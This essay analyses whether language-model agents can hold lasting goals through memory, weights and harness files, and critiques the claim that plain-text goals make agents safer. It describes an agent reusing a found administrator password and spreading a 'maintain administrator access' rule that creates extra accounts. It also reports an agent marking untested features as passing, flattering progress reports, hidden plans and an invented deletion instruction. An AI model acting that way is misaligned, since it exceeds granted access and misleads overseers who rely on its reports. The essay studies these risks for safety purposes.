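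*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting old values for facts such as addresses and schedules, because an agent that retrieves an old value alongside the new one may average the two, ask which is right or pick the old one. But a system that overwrites has to detect that something has changed. *MoM* (2026) tested Mem0, a widely used memory product, and found that it made the required change in only 8.6% of cases in one experiment. In a larger test, its rate of outdated answers rose from 43.8% to 59.2% as the history grew about fortyfold. Mem0's designers built it for ordinary conversation, which is an easier setting.

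Agents that overwrite their memory can also lose useful information. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that receive an error message when they try an invalid action. When agents rewrote their memory at every step, the message was still there after two steps in 25.6% of runs and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents repeated an invalid action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that could only add to their memory.

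A new address should therefore replace the old one, while a failed command should stay on record. Keeping every version with its date and source would serve both purposes, but the model would have to take the dates into account, so more would depend on the last of the four steps.

### When the note states the goal

A written goal passes through the same four steps. An instruction such as "Never change the billing records" has no effect on a call that doesn't receive it, and it may have little effect even when it is received. *When Does Memory Help?* reports that agents that need to combine several facts tend to act on those closest to the wording of the task.

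Harnesses can get around the retrieval problem by loading the most important notes at the start of every task. Errors in those notes then reach every later task, according to Qubit's account, and an error about the goal may be especially hard to notice. Someone could see from the game log that the Pokémon Center was in the west, but if a note misstates what the user wants, the tools still work and the tests still pass, and perhaps only the user could tell that the agent is doing the wrong job.

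Such errors can come from careless record-keeping. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memories of two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted, 86–100% appeared as confirmed facts. Hermes kept outdated values after 27–47% of revisions. When a proposal applied only under certain limits, OpenJarvis preserved those limits in 4–11% of the entries it stored.

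Suppose the agent moving a company's records suggests deleting the 2019 tables after the move, gets no answer, and writes down that the user wants them deleted. Every later session that reads the note would treat the deletion as a goal the user had assigned. An objective the agent had adopted for itself could be passed to later sessions in the same way.

Developers can at least inspect a note written in plain text. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that records which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers restore earlier versions. A developer could use this log to find the session in which the agent invented the instruction to delete the tables, but only if someone first noticed that the instruction was false.

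## Whether a stateless model can pursue a lasting goal

Someone could deny that the false note about the 2019 tables gives the agent moving a company's records a lasting goal, because each session reads the instruction afresh, acts on it and ends. The denial relies on the strong claim about stateless agents, which can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each model call starts fresh and keeps nothing from earlier calls.
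2. A goal needs a continuing holder, something that has the goal at the outset and still has it when the time comes to act.
3. Therefore no goal of a language-model agent outlasts a single call.

Most of the weight falls on the claim about a continuing holder, and the best support for it comes from Perrier and Bennett.

### The case for "ontologically stateless" agents

To say that an agent still has the goal it had an hour ago, we need a way to tell that it is the same agent. Perrier and Bennett argue that other kinds of agents have something stable that lets us do this. A human has a body and a unified mind, and persists however anyone describes them. Stable legal practices sustain a corporation. A traditional computer program has a stored state that changes by fixed rules, and querying it doesn't alter what it is.

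A language-model agent has nothing comparable, and Perrier and Bennett argue that adding storage doesn't help, because "Memory is just another form of context". Two agents can share one model and read from different stores, and one agent can switch stores halfway through a job. It is then unclear how many agents there are, or which of them has the goal. They therefore call these agents "ontologically stateless" even when they have notes and tools. On this view, someone who watches a week of consistent work may be mistaking separate outputs for the work of a single agent.

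They also consider the objection that a model's weights serve as a memory. They accept that weights retain information, but reply that nobody can reliably locate it there and that the model's output based on it can be wrong. That reply concerns what observers can find out and how far they can trust it, but a tendency that nobody can locate in the weights could still affect every call.

A later paper makes the case more precise. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, break an agent's identity into ingredients such as its role, goals and constraints, and distinguish two ways in which these can be present. Each ingredient may be active at some step within a stretch of the run, or all of them may be active at the same step. If ◇ means "at some step in this stretch", then

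◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q, but ◇p and ◇q do not imply ◇(p and q).

Suppose only the odd-numbered calls of the records agent receive the instruction to move every table, and only the even-numbered calls receive the instruction never to change the billing records. Any two consecutive calls include both instructions between them, so the agent could pass a test that covers each in turn, even though it would never choose an action with both instructions in its input.

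This could easily happen in a harness that retrieves notes by their similarity to the current query. In one of Perrier and Bennett's examples, the harness may not retrieve the agent's safety constraints when the query is about investments. The proof shows only that such agents can exist, and Perrier and Bennett leave measuring how common they are to future work. If a harness puts both the goal and its limits in the standing instructions, every call includes them.

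Their formal model also leaves out the language model's weights. An ingredient counts as active only if it is present in the context, the memory store, the retrieved documents or a set of policy flags, so a tendency that training had put in the weights would not count as an ingredient.

### A chess player that reads only the board

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player that relies on just such a tendency. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to estimate the chance of winning after a given move. The input is a 77-token description of the current position, including two move counters but not the moves that led there. In a position s, the program scores every legal move a and plays the one with the highest score:

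move(s) = the a that maximises Q(s, a)

The network learned Q from 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. During play it doesn't search through future moves or keep a record of a plan.

Every move therefore comes from a fresh computation, yet the program plays for checkmate throughout the game. The largest version solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a full sequence of correct moves, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. The program changes its attack when the opponent changes the defence, so it is pursuing checkmate and not just repeating a fixed routine. Q stays the same from move to move, and the board preserves the results of earlier moves.

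The program had two weaknesses that seem to result from having no memory. It assigned a 100% chance of winning to every forced mate, however long. In one game it could have forced mate in three moves but chose a line that needed five, and nothing ensured that it would continue that line on the next move. It also couldn't detect when a position had occurred before, so it could accidentally allow a draw by threefold repetition. The researchers added a check for repetition and used Stockfish to choose when several moves were almost certain to win, so the program achieved its high rating with a little outside help. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes the same two faults in SOLIS, another chess program that ignores past moves.

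In principle, a player doesn't need memory to avoid either fault. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Seven (2026) proves that a player who can force a win in chess can do so without repeating a position, choosing each move based only on the current position.

The proof uses the rule that a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. For a winning position P, let H(P) be the highest value of that move count at which the player can still force the win. At P, the player makes the move that would win even if the count stood at H(P). If no capture or pawn move occurs, the next position P′ must still be winning with the count one higher, so

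H(P′) ≥ H(P) + 1

H therefore rises with every such move, whichever side makes it. If the game returned to P, H(P) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Captures and pawn moves can't be part of a repetition either, because no later move can undo them.

H gives the player a measure of progress that it can work out from the board. The program built by Ruoss and colleagues had no such measure, because it scored many winning moves equally, at 100%. Its indecision came from that scoring as well as from its lack of memory. However, Seven's proof covers only positions where a player can force a win, and it offers no practical way to calculate H.

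The chess program shows that a goal can outlast a call, but not that it can outlast a run, because checkmate falls within a single game. The program plays to win every game, but it would not sacrifice one game to improve its chances in the next. A goal that outlasts the run needs a scoring rule that gives weight to outcomes after the run ends. Suppose training had made the records agent tend to favour whatever makes next year's audit easier. Each session would find a database that earlier sessions had partly arranged for the audit, and could continue that work without a note, just as the chess program can continue from the position on the board.

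### One bit in a corridor

A chess player can see nearly everything they need on the board, but many tasks require information the agent can no longer see. Researchers test whether agents can handle such tasks with the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces to Bakker's work in 2001. At the start of a corridor, a sign points left or right with equal probability. The agent then walks past identical cells to a junction, where it has to turn the way the sign pointed. In one version, the corridor is ten cells long, and the agent earns 4 points for a correct turn and loses 0.1 for a wrong one.

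A policy that sees only the present view receives the same input at the junction whichever way the sign pointed. If it turns left with probability p, then

P(correct turn) = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

The average reward in this case is 1.95 points. Because the model is stateless, no choice of p can raise that average, and neither can a larger model or better training.

Now give the same kind of fixed policy a place to write one letter:

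(action, new memory) = f(observation, memory)

| Observation | Memory read | Action | Memory written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign pointing left | Empty | Walk forward | L |
| Sign pointing right | Empty | Walk forward | R |
| Corridor | L | Walk forward | L |
| Corridor | R | Walk forward | R |
| Junction | L | Turn left | Empty |
| Junction | R | Turn right | Empty |

This policy always turns the correct way and earns 4 points. The function f is the same at every step and retains nothing, but its action at the junction depends on a sign that disappeared ten cells earlier. Each new memory depends on the latest observation and the previous memory, so it can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates that, for a two-way sign, an agent needs at least one bit of memory along the corridor and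 none after the junction.

In a language-model agent, f is a model call together with the harness code that handles its output. The observation is a new message or tool result, and the memory is the transcript, notes and files. Although the model is stateless, the agent has a state and a rule for updating it, which is what computer scientists ordinarily mean by a stateful system. Perrier and Bennett's later paper uses a formal model with the same structure, in which the scaffold (their term for the prompts, memory and tools around the language model) has a state and a function that updates it.

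That state can include half-finished purchases and calendar triggers as well as notes, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously. If the records agent set a reminder to start a new run in March, the reminder could preserve an objective through months when nobody called the model.

### Policies with external memory

Researchers studied this arrangement long before language-model agents existed. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling compare it to leaving a book by the front door to remember to take it to work. Their agent chooses each action from its current input alone, but some actions set or clear bits of memory that form part of its next input.

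One of their examples is a cart that travels back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but can't sense whether it is carrying a load. Between the two points, the cart must go right when empty and left when full, although its view is the same in both cases. A single bit solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and goes right while the bit is set, then clears it at the loading point and goes left.

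Peshkin and colleagues state that, with enough memory bits, the best policy that chooses from the current input alone makes the whole agent behave optimally, even though part of its environment is hidden. This assumes that the bits stay as written and that the agent has found the best policy. Ordinary files meet the storage requirements well enough, but finding the policy can be hard. They tested two learning methods on five small problems. When they added a second loading point that led to a penalty, one method consistently came close to the best policy and the other did not. In *The act of remembering* (2020), agents trained with two standard learning methods failed to use a single bit consistently in another small task, partly because an agent can change the bit regardless of what has happened and so end up with a false record of its situation.

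### The universality result

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proves the much broader result that a real language model with external memory is computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. A deterministic model with a limited input length isn't universal by itself, because it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

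Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory that stores values under names, and left the weights unchanged. In each cycle, a short program does the following:

1. It fetches the next prompt from memory and fills in any stored values that the prompt calls for.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. It picks out the instructions in the model's output by simple pattern matching, and updates the memory.

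Schuurmans then wrote a set of prompts that make this system imitate a known universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. At each step the machine reads a symbol and, depending on its state, writes a symbol, moves one place along its tape and enters its next state. Only 29 different prompts can arise, so he proved the result by running all 29 and checking that the model gave the correct output for each.

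The proof assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. It also requires the model to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, so Schuurmans turned off the randomness in its sampling. Even then, he found the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable results from if-then-else instructions. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the result also depends on pattern matching done outside the model, and argues that language models can be universal without external memory.

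The result means that a frozen model with external memory could follow any rule for choosing actions that a computer could, including one that pursues a single outcome for months. In Schuurmans's construction, however, that rule would be in the stored prompts and the model would act as the processor, so one could say the goal belongs to the program and not to the model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) similarly defines a persistent agent by its identity record, memory and code, and treats the model as a replaceable part. If a developer put a different model into such an agent, a goal in its files could survive, whereas the chess player's tendency to play for mate would disappear with its weights. Which description is correct makes little difference to the company whose tables the agent deletes.

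### What can break the continuity

Both the corridor policy and the universal machine assume perfect storage. Suppose instead that the corridor agent loses its letter with probability ℓ at each step, and guesses at the junction if the letter has gone. After n steps,

P(correct turn) = ½ + ½ × (1 − ℓ)ⁿ

With a 1% loss per step, the agent turns correctly about 95% of the time after 10 steps, 68% after 100, and 52% after 300, which is barely better than an agent with no memory.

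Agents can compensate for unreliable memory, however. *More Than Irrational* (2025) modelled agents in a similar maze. An agent with a 40% chance of losing the memory learned to observe the clue for longer, and one with a 70% chance learned to go back and check it. An agent with no memory guessed without looking. Going back works only if the clue is still there, but in a language-model agent, compaction may have removed the user's original request.

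Random sampling can change a goal stored in notes but not a tendency stored in the weights. An odd output at call 40 leaves the tendency just as strong at call 41, although the action itself may have done lasting damage. One bad rewrite of a note, however, can change the goal for every later call. The universal machine is even more fragile, because a single wrong symbol could derail the computation. With an average of one random error per thousand calls, it would have only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand calls without an error.

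Differences between prompts pose a harder problem for goals carried by weights. The chess network always receives its input in the same 77-token format, while an agent's input may be an email in one call and an error log in the next. The same weights may produce different tendencies in those two calls. A model that favoured easy audits only when the prompt mentioned accounting would not have a stable goal. Perrier and Bennett warn that adding context can also weaken the influence of earlier context. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes measuring continuity, consistency, persistence and recovery under different harnesses, a sensible way to find out how serious these effects are.

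To pursue one goal as circumstances change, an agent has to remember the goal but replace outdated facts about how to reach it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an endless series of T-mazes, each with a new sign that cancels the old one. If the signs are random, an agent that remembered only the first would choose correctly about half the time in later mazes.

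None of these possibility results shows that ordinary training produces a lasting goal. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on evaluations of how likely each move was to win, so it is unsurprising that it pursues checkmate. Learning can fail even in the corridor. In one set of tests in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, all eight training runs learned to carry a one-bit clue along corridors of up to 20 cells, but only five managed it at 40 cells and six at 80. Whether training on long runs favours lasting goals in language-model agents is a separate empirical question.

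### The premise that fails

A goal doesn't need a holder inside the model that carries over from one call to the next. The chess player has no such holder and still plays for mate. A goal may plausibly need something that lasts to hold it, but the weights, the notes or the database can do that. The fact that each call starts fresh is therefore no reason to conclude that a long agent run can't pursue a long-term goal.

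A long-term goal, in the sense used here, is a tendency to steer toward an outcome, and a fixed model with an external memory can do that whether or not it counts as a subject. Someone could insist that only a unified subject can have a goal and that a model with a folder of notes isn't one. Perrier and Bennett's doubts about identity might support that view. But denying the system a goal in this richer sense would not protect its overseers, because the system could still steer toward the same outcome.

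Statelessness doesn't rule out long-term goals, but it does prevent a model call from acting on anything learned earlier in the run unless some trace of it remains in the call's input or in the world the agent can observe. If the weights stay fixed, an objective that first arises during a run must therefore leave such a trace to affect later calls. People may have a chance to find the trace if it is readable. A tendency already in the weights needs no trace, so a search of the agent's notes could miss it.

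Perrier and Bennett's claim that continuity is fragile also holds as a claim about likelihood. How fragile it is depends on both the model and the harness. An agent running on the same weights could pursue an objective for weeks with one set of files and lose it within an hour with another, so testing the model alone can't establish what the agent will do.

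## The argument that goals written in plain text are safer

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents are safer than other kinds of AI, partly because they keep their goals in ordinary language, in text files that people can read. These agents also act much as everyday psychology would predict of a person, making plans that serve their desires based on their beliefs. A developer could therefore tell an agent what to pursue, check what it is pursuing and predict what it will do next.

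Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the argument to Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Carlsmith multiplies several probabilities, each conditional on AGI and on the earlier steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revise his estimate in two ways.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large revision | Smaller revision |
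|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than similar AGI that might | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

They offer the figures as illustrations and put the overall reduction at about a factor of ten. But the revisions all rely on one assumption, that the written goal is the one driving the agent. Suppose this holds with probability r, and that the risk stays at 10% if it fails. On their more optimistic figures,

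risk = r × 0.0005 + (1 − r) × 0.10

If r is 0.9, the risk is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% of cases where the text doesn't match the behaviour.

### The agents of Smallville

The agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind live in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. A program adds the resident's observations to a "memory stream", a growing list of sentences, and calls a language model (gpt-3.5-turbo) to do several separate jobs: score memories for importance, pick out the relevant ones, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day canvassing, and by the end the whole town was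 discussing his chances.

Sam's desires are sentences in a file, and they affect its behavior because the program passes them to the model when requesting a plan. The model may receive only a question about what someone with certain beliefs and desires would do. In a current coding agent such as Codex, by contrast, each call includes a list of tools and file permissions, so the model can infer from its input that it is operating a computer.

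### Misspecified rewards

A reward is misspecified when the formula that scores an AI system in training fails to capture what its designers want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an agent that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its model has enough common sense to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

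That seems right about the brick, but the language model was also trained with rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite work by Perez and colleagues, who found that models trained on human approval tend to express the views they expect users to hold. Such a model, clearly instructed to report honestly on the progress of a database migration, may still give its manager the good news the manager seems to hope for.

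In Anthropic's harness of November 2025, a clear written instruction failed to control behaviour. The feature list gave the steps for checking each feature, yet the agent marked features as passing without testing them properly. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether past rewards caused this or the model was just careless. Either way, someone who read the list would have learned what the agent was supposed to do but been misled about what it was doing.

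### Misgeneralized goals

Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal if two goals lead to the same behaviour in training. In one experiment that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to pick the gem. Pursuing either the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training. A person can tell a language agent which of the two matters, even if they have always occurred together.

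This is an advantage over the maze agent, to which nobody could explain anything, but an explanation covers only the distinctions the person thinks to mention. "Move the company's records" leaves open whether drafts, backups and the files of former customers count as records. The model has to fill these gaps with tendencies from its training, and those can misgeneralize too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to give helpful answers to harmless questions and then explained how to steal without getting caught.

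Each call also interprets the instruction afresh. A call that has just read a storage bill may decide that old backups aren't worth moving, while one that has just read a legal notice may decide to keep everything. If the harness sends the full transcript, later calls will probably follow the earlier interpretations it contains, which makes the run more consistent but can entrench an early misreading.

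A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked what happens when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs to understand its instructions. If people have to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model, language agents may be too slow to compete. The commenter also doubted that text can hold all of an agent's desires. A person planning a project can consult written aims, but also has many beliefs and preferences they never put into words. An agent's written goals may be similarly incomplete, with the model's weights supplying the rest.

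### Uninterpretable systems

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the neural network inside a language agent is hard to interpret. They compare it to a human brain, whose neurons are also hard to interpret, although we can explain what people do by their reasons. In their view, we can find out what a language agent wants by reading the sentences in its memory. They also suggest having a second model, such as GPT-4, rate the danger of each plan so that the program can block dangerous ones.

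However, a sentence in memory may not influence what the agent does. Anyone who read the airline's records in Wu and colleagues' Gold-status test, for example, would have expected the agent to refuse the compensation it granted. The comparison with people also supports a weaker conclusion than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw, because people often misstate their own reasons, and we check their statements against their behavior.

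Someone also has to read the text. A transcript of 600,000 tokens is about 450,000 words, which would take a person 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A second model can read it much faster, but then safety depends on how well that model detects trouble and whether the agent's written reasoning reflects how it reached its decisions. Users of a hosted model can't read any reasoning that is encrypted.

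### Could the model hide a plan of its own?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an agent built on a future model, "GPT-10", which has developed its own goals. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely because the model isn't told that its output controls an agent. They also argue that, because the model's weights don't change during use, it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

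A commenter objected that training can effectively teach a model that it is the basis of an agent. The commenter said that developers already adjusted the weights by judging the model's behaviour over fairly long tasks, which could give it tendencies that carry over badly to other settings. Kirk-Giannini replied by asking the commenter to imagine being a model that answers hundreds of thousands of users and forgets every prompt afterwards. To misuse an agent, the model would have to work out that certain prompts came from that agent, plan how to manipulate it, and store the plan where the model could find it again but observers couldn't.

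Current harnesses remove some of these obstacles by telling the model which tools it has and, in some cases, giving it a folder for notes. The model would still have to form a harmful plan and hide it, and the design of these harnesses is not evidence that any model has done so. But a model does not need a hidden store to pursue a goal across calls, because a tendency in its weights can start afresh in every call, as the chess program's tendency to play for mate does.

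In his last reply, Kirk-Giannini said that an agent trained in this way is a different kind of system from the ones in Smallville. The paper claims only that some ways of setting up a language agent are safer, and he was willing to accept that others might not be. The commenter then pointed out that the paper's estimate of overall risk depends on which kind people build, and expected agent-trained models to be more useful or more profitable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had predicted that customers would prefer systems they could interpret. On the narrow question of whether the model knows its role, the coding agents of 2026 fit the commenter's description better.

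Making goals readable also doesn't stop people from writing harmful ones. Yum argued in 2024 that making AI easier to align could make it less safe overall, because it makes AI more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was about catastrophes in which people lose control of AI, which makes misuse a separate issue.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler would rather avoid building a single persistent agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that very capable AI could consist of many services, each of which performs a bounded task. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but training that rewarded both quality and efficiency would direct all its computation to the text being translated.

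Instrumental convergence is the argument that nearly any goal gives an AI system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Drexler replies that these reasons are closely tied to final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. A system whose task ends within a few hours needn't have such reasons, however intelligent it is.

A single model call closely resembles one of these services, but a harness can join bounded calls into a project with no fixed end. Anthropic has already used a feature list to join short sessions into one long project. A coordinating program could issue ten-minute tasks toward one objective for years. Short calls therefore offer little protection unless someone also limits the whole project.

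Drexler's later design, in *The open agency model*, includes such limits. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people guide the choice, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan on a schedule and a budget. The goal comes in as a prompt, so changing it means writing a new one. Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Drexler relies on plans being written down where others can examine them. But he doesn't share their confidence in language agents, and in a note he calls agents based on language models "opaque, unitary" and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI.

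One commenter on Drexler's text objected that a single agent can also have a deadline and a budget, and that a written plan may be deceptive, so overseers would need to examine the model's activations while it writes the plan. The commenter added that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift towards bad outcomes, as corporations of decent people sometimes do.

Another commenter calculated that a person who chooses among plans contributes little to them. Picking one of N proposals conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, so a choice among four billion would supply about 32 bits, while a plan for an advanced task may contain many thousands. A choice among eight supplies at most three bits, and almost everything else in the plan comes from the model. That can still be enough to reject a dangerous plan, if the person recognises the danger and at least one of the eight is safe. The commenter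 suggested repeated feedback for shaping a plan in detail.

The 2019 report also predates today's general-purpose models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, still endorses much of the report but faults it for neglecting foundation models, large models that can serve as the basis for many tasks. The 2019 report had suggested that developers would train a separate small system for each job. If one foundation model is now used as planner, critic and worker, all three share the same weights and probably the same blind spots.

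Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes to keep components from colluding by giving them opposed roles, different training and limited means of communication. A developer who uses one model for every role gives up the protection of different training. The essay also treats goal-directed behaviour in AI as learned patterns that context activates, with no underlying drive to survive. That may be true of current models, but a pattern can still work like a lasting goal if every call contains the context that activates it. Drexler counts reward hacking and deceptive alignment (a model behaving well to conceal other aims) among the remaining risks, and regards them as problems of engineering and governance.

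### Whose goal is in the file?

If the records agent reads a note saying that the user wants the 2019 tables deleted, and deletes them, it is unclear whether the model had that goal or merely followed the note. Philosophers have argued over a similar question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, but she remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

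Clark and Chalmers count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he reads there without checking. Not everything a person could look up would qualify. They more tentatively add a fourth condition, that he accepted the information at some point in the past. Standing instructions that a harness loads in every call meet the first two conditions well. The notes in Lenton and colleagues' test of the prime-agent harness don't meet them well, because the right rule usually failed to reach the model.

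Otto differs from a model call because he continues to exist between one look at the notebook and the next, and can decide to consult it. A model call ends soon after it reads the file, so there is no mind inside the model that had the goal yesterday and looks it up today. If anything resembles Otto with his notebook, it is the whole system of model, harness and files.

Critics reject the claim even for Otto. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it, and that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them. Robert Rupert thinks it simpler to say that Otto's mind uses an external aid. Human memory also has features that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of material people produced themselves. If these critics are right, the agent's file is a tool, and the model has at most a disposition to act on the goals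 it reads.

A developer can investigate where an objective sits without settling that dispute, by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Change | If the file holds the objective | If the weights hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the goal in the file | The agent pursues the new goal | The agent continues as before |
| Keep the file and replace the model | The agent continues as before | The agent stops pursuing the objective |

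An agent's action may depend on both the wording of its goal file and the model that reads it. Suppose the file says to tidy up the old database, and the model tends to read "tidy up" as permission to delete. Changing either the wording or the model could then prevent the deletion.

The company that owns the tables can usually predict what the system will do by knowing the goal of the whole system. Hallgren (2026), in *Taxonomy of agents*, treats features such as memory as parts of a model that an observer chooses because it predicts well. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise say that none of their arguments require language agents to have real mental states, as long as the agents behave as if they did. If the system reliably deletes whatever the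 file lists, the company can predict the deletion without deciding which part of the system had the goal.

A prediction of this kind holds only while the system stays the same. If a developer moves the same model into a payroll system, it no longer has the records file but keeps every tendency in its weights. To predict what the payroll agent will do, the developer needs to know what the model tends to do when the file has different contents or is empty.

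## How an objective the agent chose could persist through its notes

A person normally writes an agent's goal file, but many agents can write in such files too. An objective that the model writes there during a single call could direct the next hundred calls that read the file, even if nobody assigned it and the model's weights don't favour it in general.

### From a passing idea to a standing rule

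Suppose the agent moving a company's records hits a permission error on its second day. It finds an administrator password in an old script, uses it and finishes the step. Then it adds a line to its notes, "Keep administrator access, needed for the move." After the notes have been summarized twice, the line has become "Standing rule: maintain administrator access on all servers." A month after the move ends, a new session starts work on the company's payroll system, reads the rule, and creates a second administrator account in case the first one expires. It records the new account in the notes, with a reminder to keep it active.

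The agent now has an objective that nobody assigned and that extends beyond any single run, although nothing very strange happened in any single call. The original line more or less served the assigned goal. The objective had to pass through seven steps to get from that line to the second account, and something could have stopped it at each one.

| Step | What happens | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
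| Arise | A call produces an objective beyond the task | Training that keeps the model to its task, or permissions too narrow for the idea to come up |
| Write | The call records it somewhere that lasts | A harness without free-form notes, such as one where sessions may change only a pass-or-fail field |
| Survive | Each summary or rewriting keeps it | Limited space, or instructions to keep only facts about the task |
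| Retrieve | A later call receives it | Separate notes for each project, or a search that doesn't connect the line with the new task |
| Obey | The later call treats it as an order | A label showing that an agent wrote the line and no user approved it |
| Act | The call does something it wouldn't otherwise have done | Tool permissions, a person's approval, or a monitor that blocks the action |
| Rewrite | The call records the objective again | Notes that expire or that agents can't edit |

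An objective could persist more easily if the agent's notes phrase it as a rule. Anthropic's default prompt for summaries includes instructions to record lessons learned and next steps, and "maintain administrator access" could pass for either. A later model call may also follow the line because the other notes are true and useful, and a model that ignored its notes would be bad at long tasks.

In the last step, each session that reads the rule also writes it down again for later sessions. The rule can then persist even after the file where it first appeared is gone. If sessions only read the rule, it lasts until someone cleans up that file.

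### How many handoffs a line can survive

The arithmetic for repeated summaries applies here too. If a line survives each handoff with probability s, independently of the others, it survives n handoffs with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.9 and n = 20, that is about 12%. Now suppose the agent keeps two copies, say in a notes file and a task list. Each copy survives a handoff with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and whenever one is missing the next session restores it from the one that remains. The line disappears only if both copies fail at the same handoff, so

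P(line survives) = (1 − (1 − s)²)ⁿ = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If sessions didn't restore a missing copy, a second copy would raise the figure only from 12% to 23%. A session could restore one without planning to preserve anything, just by making its task list agree with its notes.

| Arrangement | Survives 20 handoffs |
|---|---|
| One copy | 12% |
| Two copies, never restored | 23% |
| Two copies, restored at every handoff | 82% |
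| The same, with a 5% chance at each handoff that a reset wipes both | 29% |
| The same as the third row, with a reviewer who finds and deletes both copies 10% of the time | 10% |

The last two rows depend on failures that the copies share. Two files in one folder aren't independent if a single command can delete the folder. If each review has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching the line, review cancels the whole benefit of the second copy. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a reviewer who thought the line looked harmless once will probably think so again.

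The 0.9 is only an illustration, and the model treats a line as either present or gone. But in the records example, the line survived with different wording. The words "needed for the move" limited the original rule to one job, and it became dangerous when a summary dropped them.

### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

The notes may not need to mention an objective. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that new beliefs can change how an agent acts on its existing goals. By memory he means learning during use that lasts beyond one session. He expects developers to add it because an agent without it is like an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the subtleties of the job.

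Most of what such an agent learned would be harmless, such as which folder a report goes in. But some beliefs change the scope of a goal. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might similarly conclude that some animals or AI systems are people, and store that belief. It would still follow the same values but apply them very differently.

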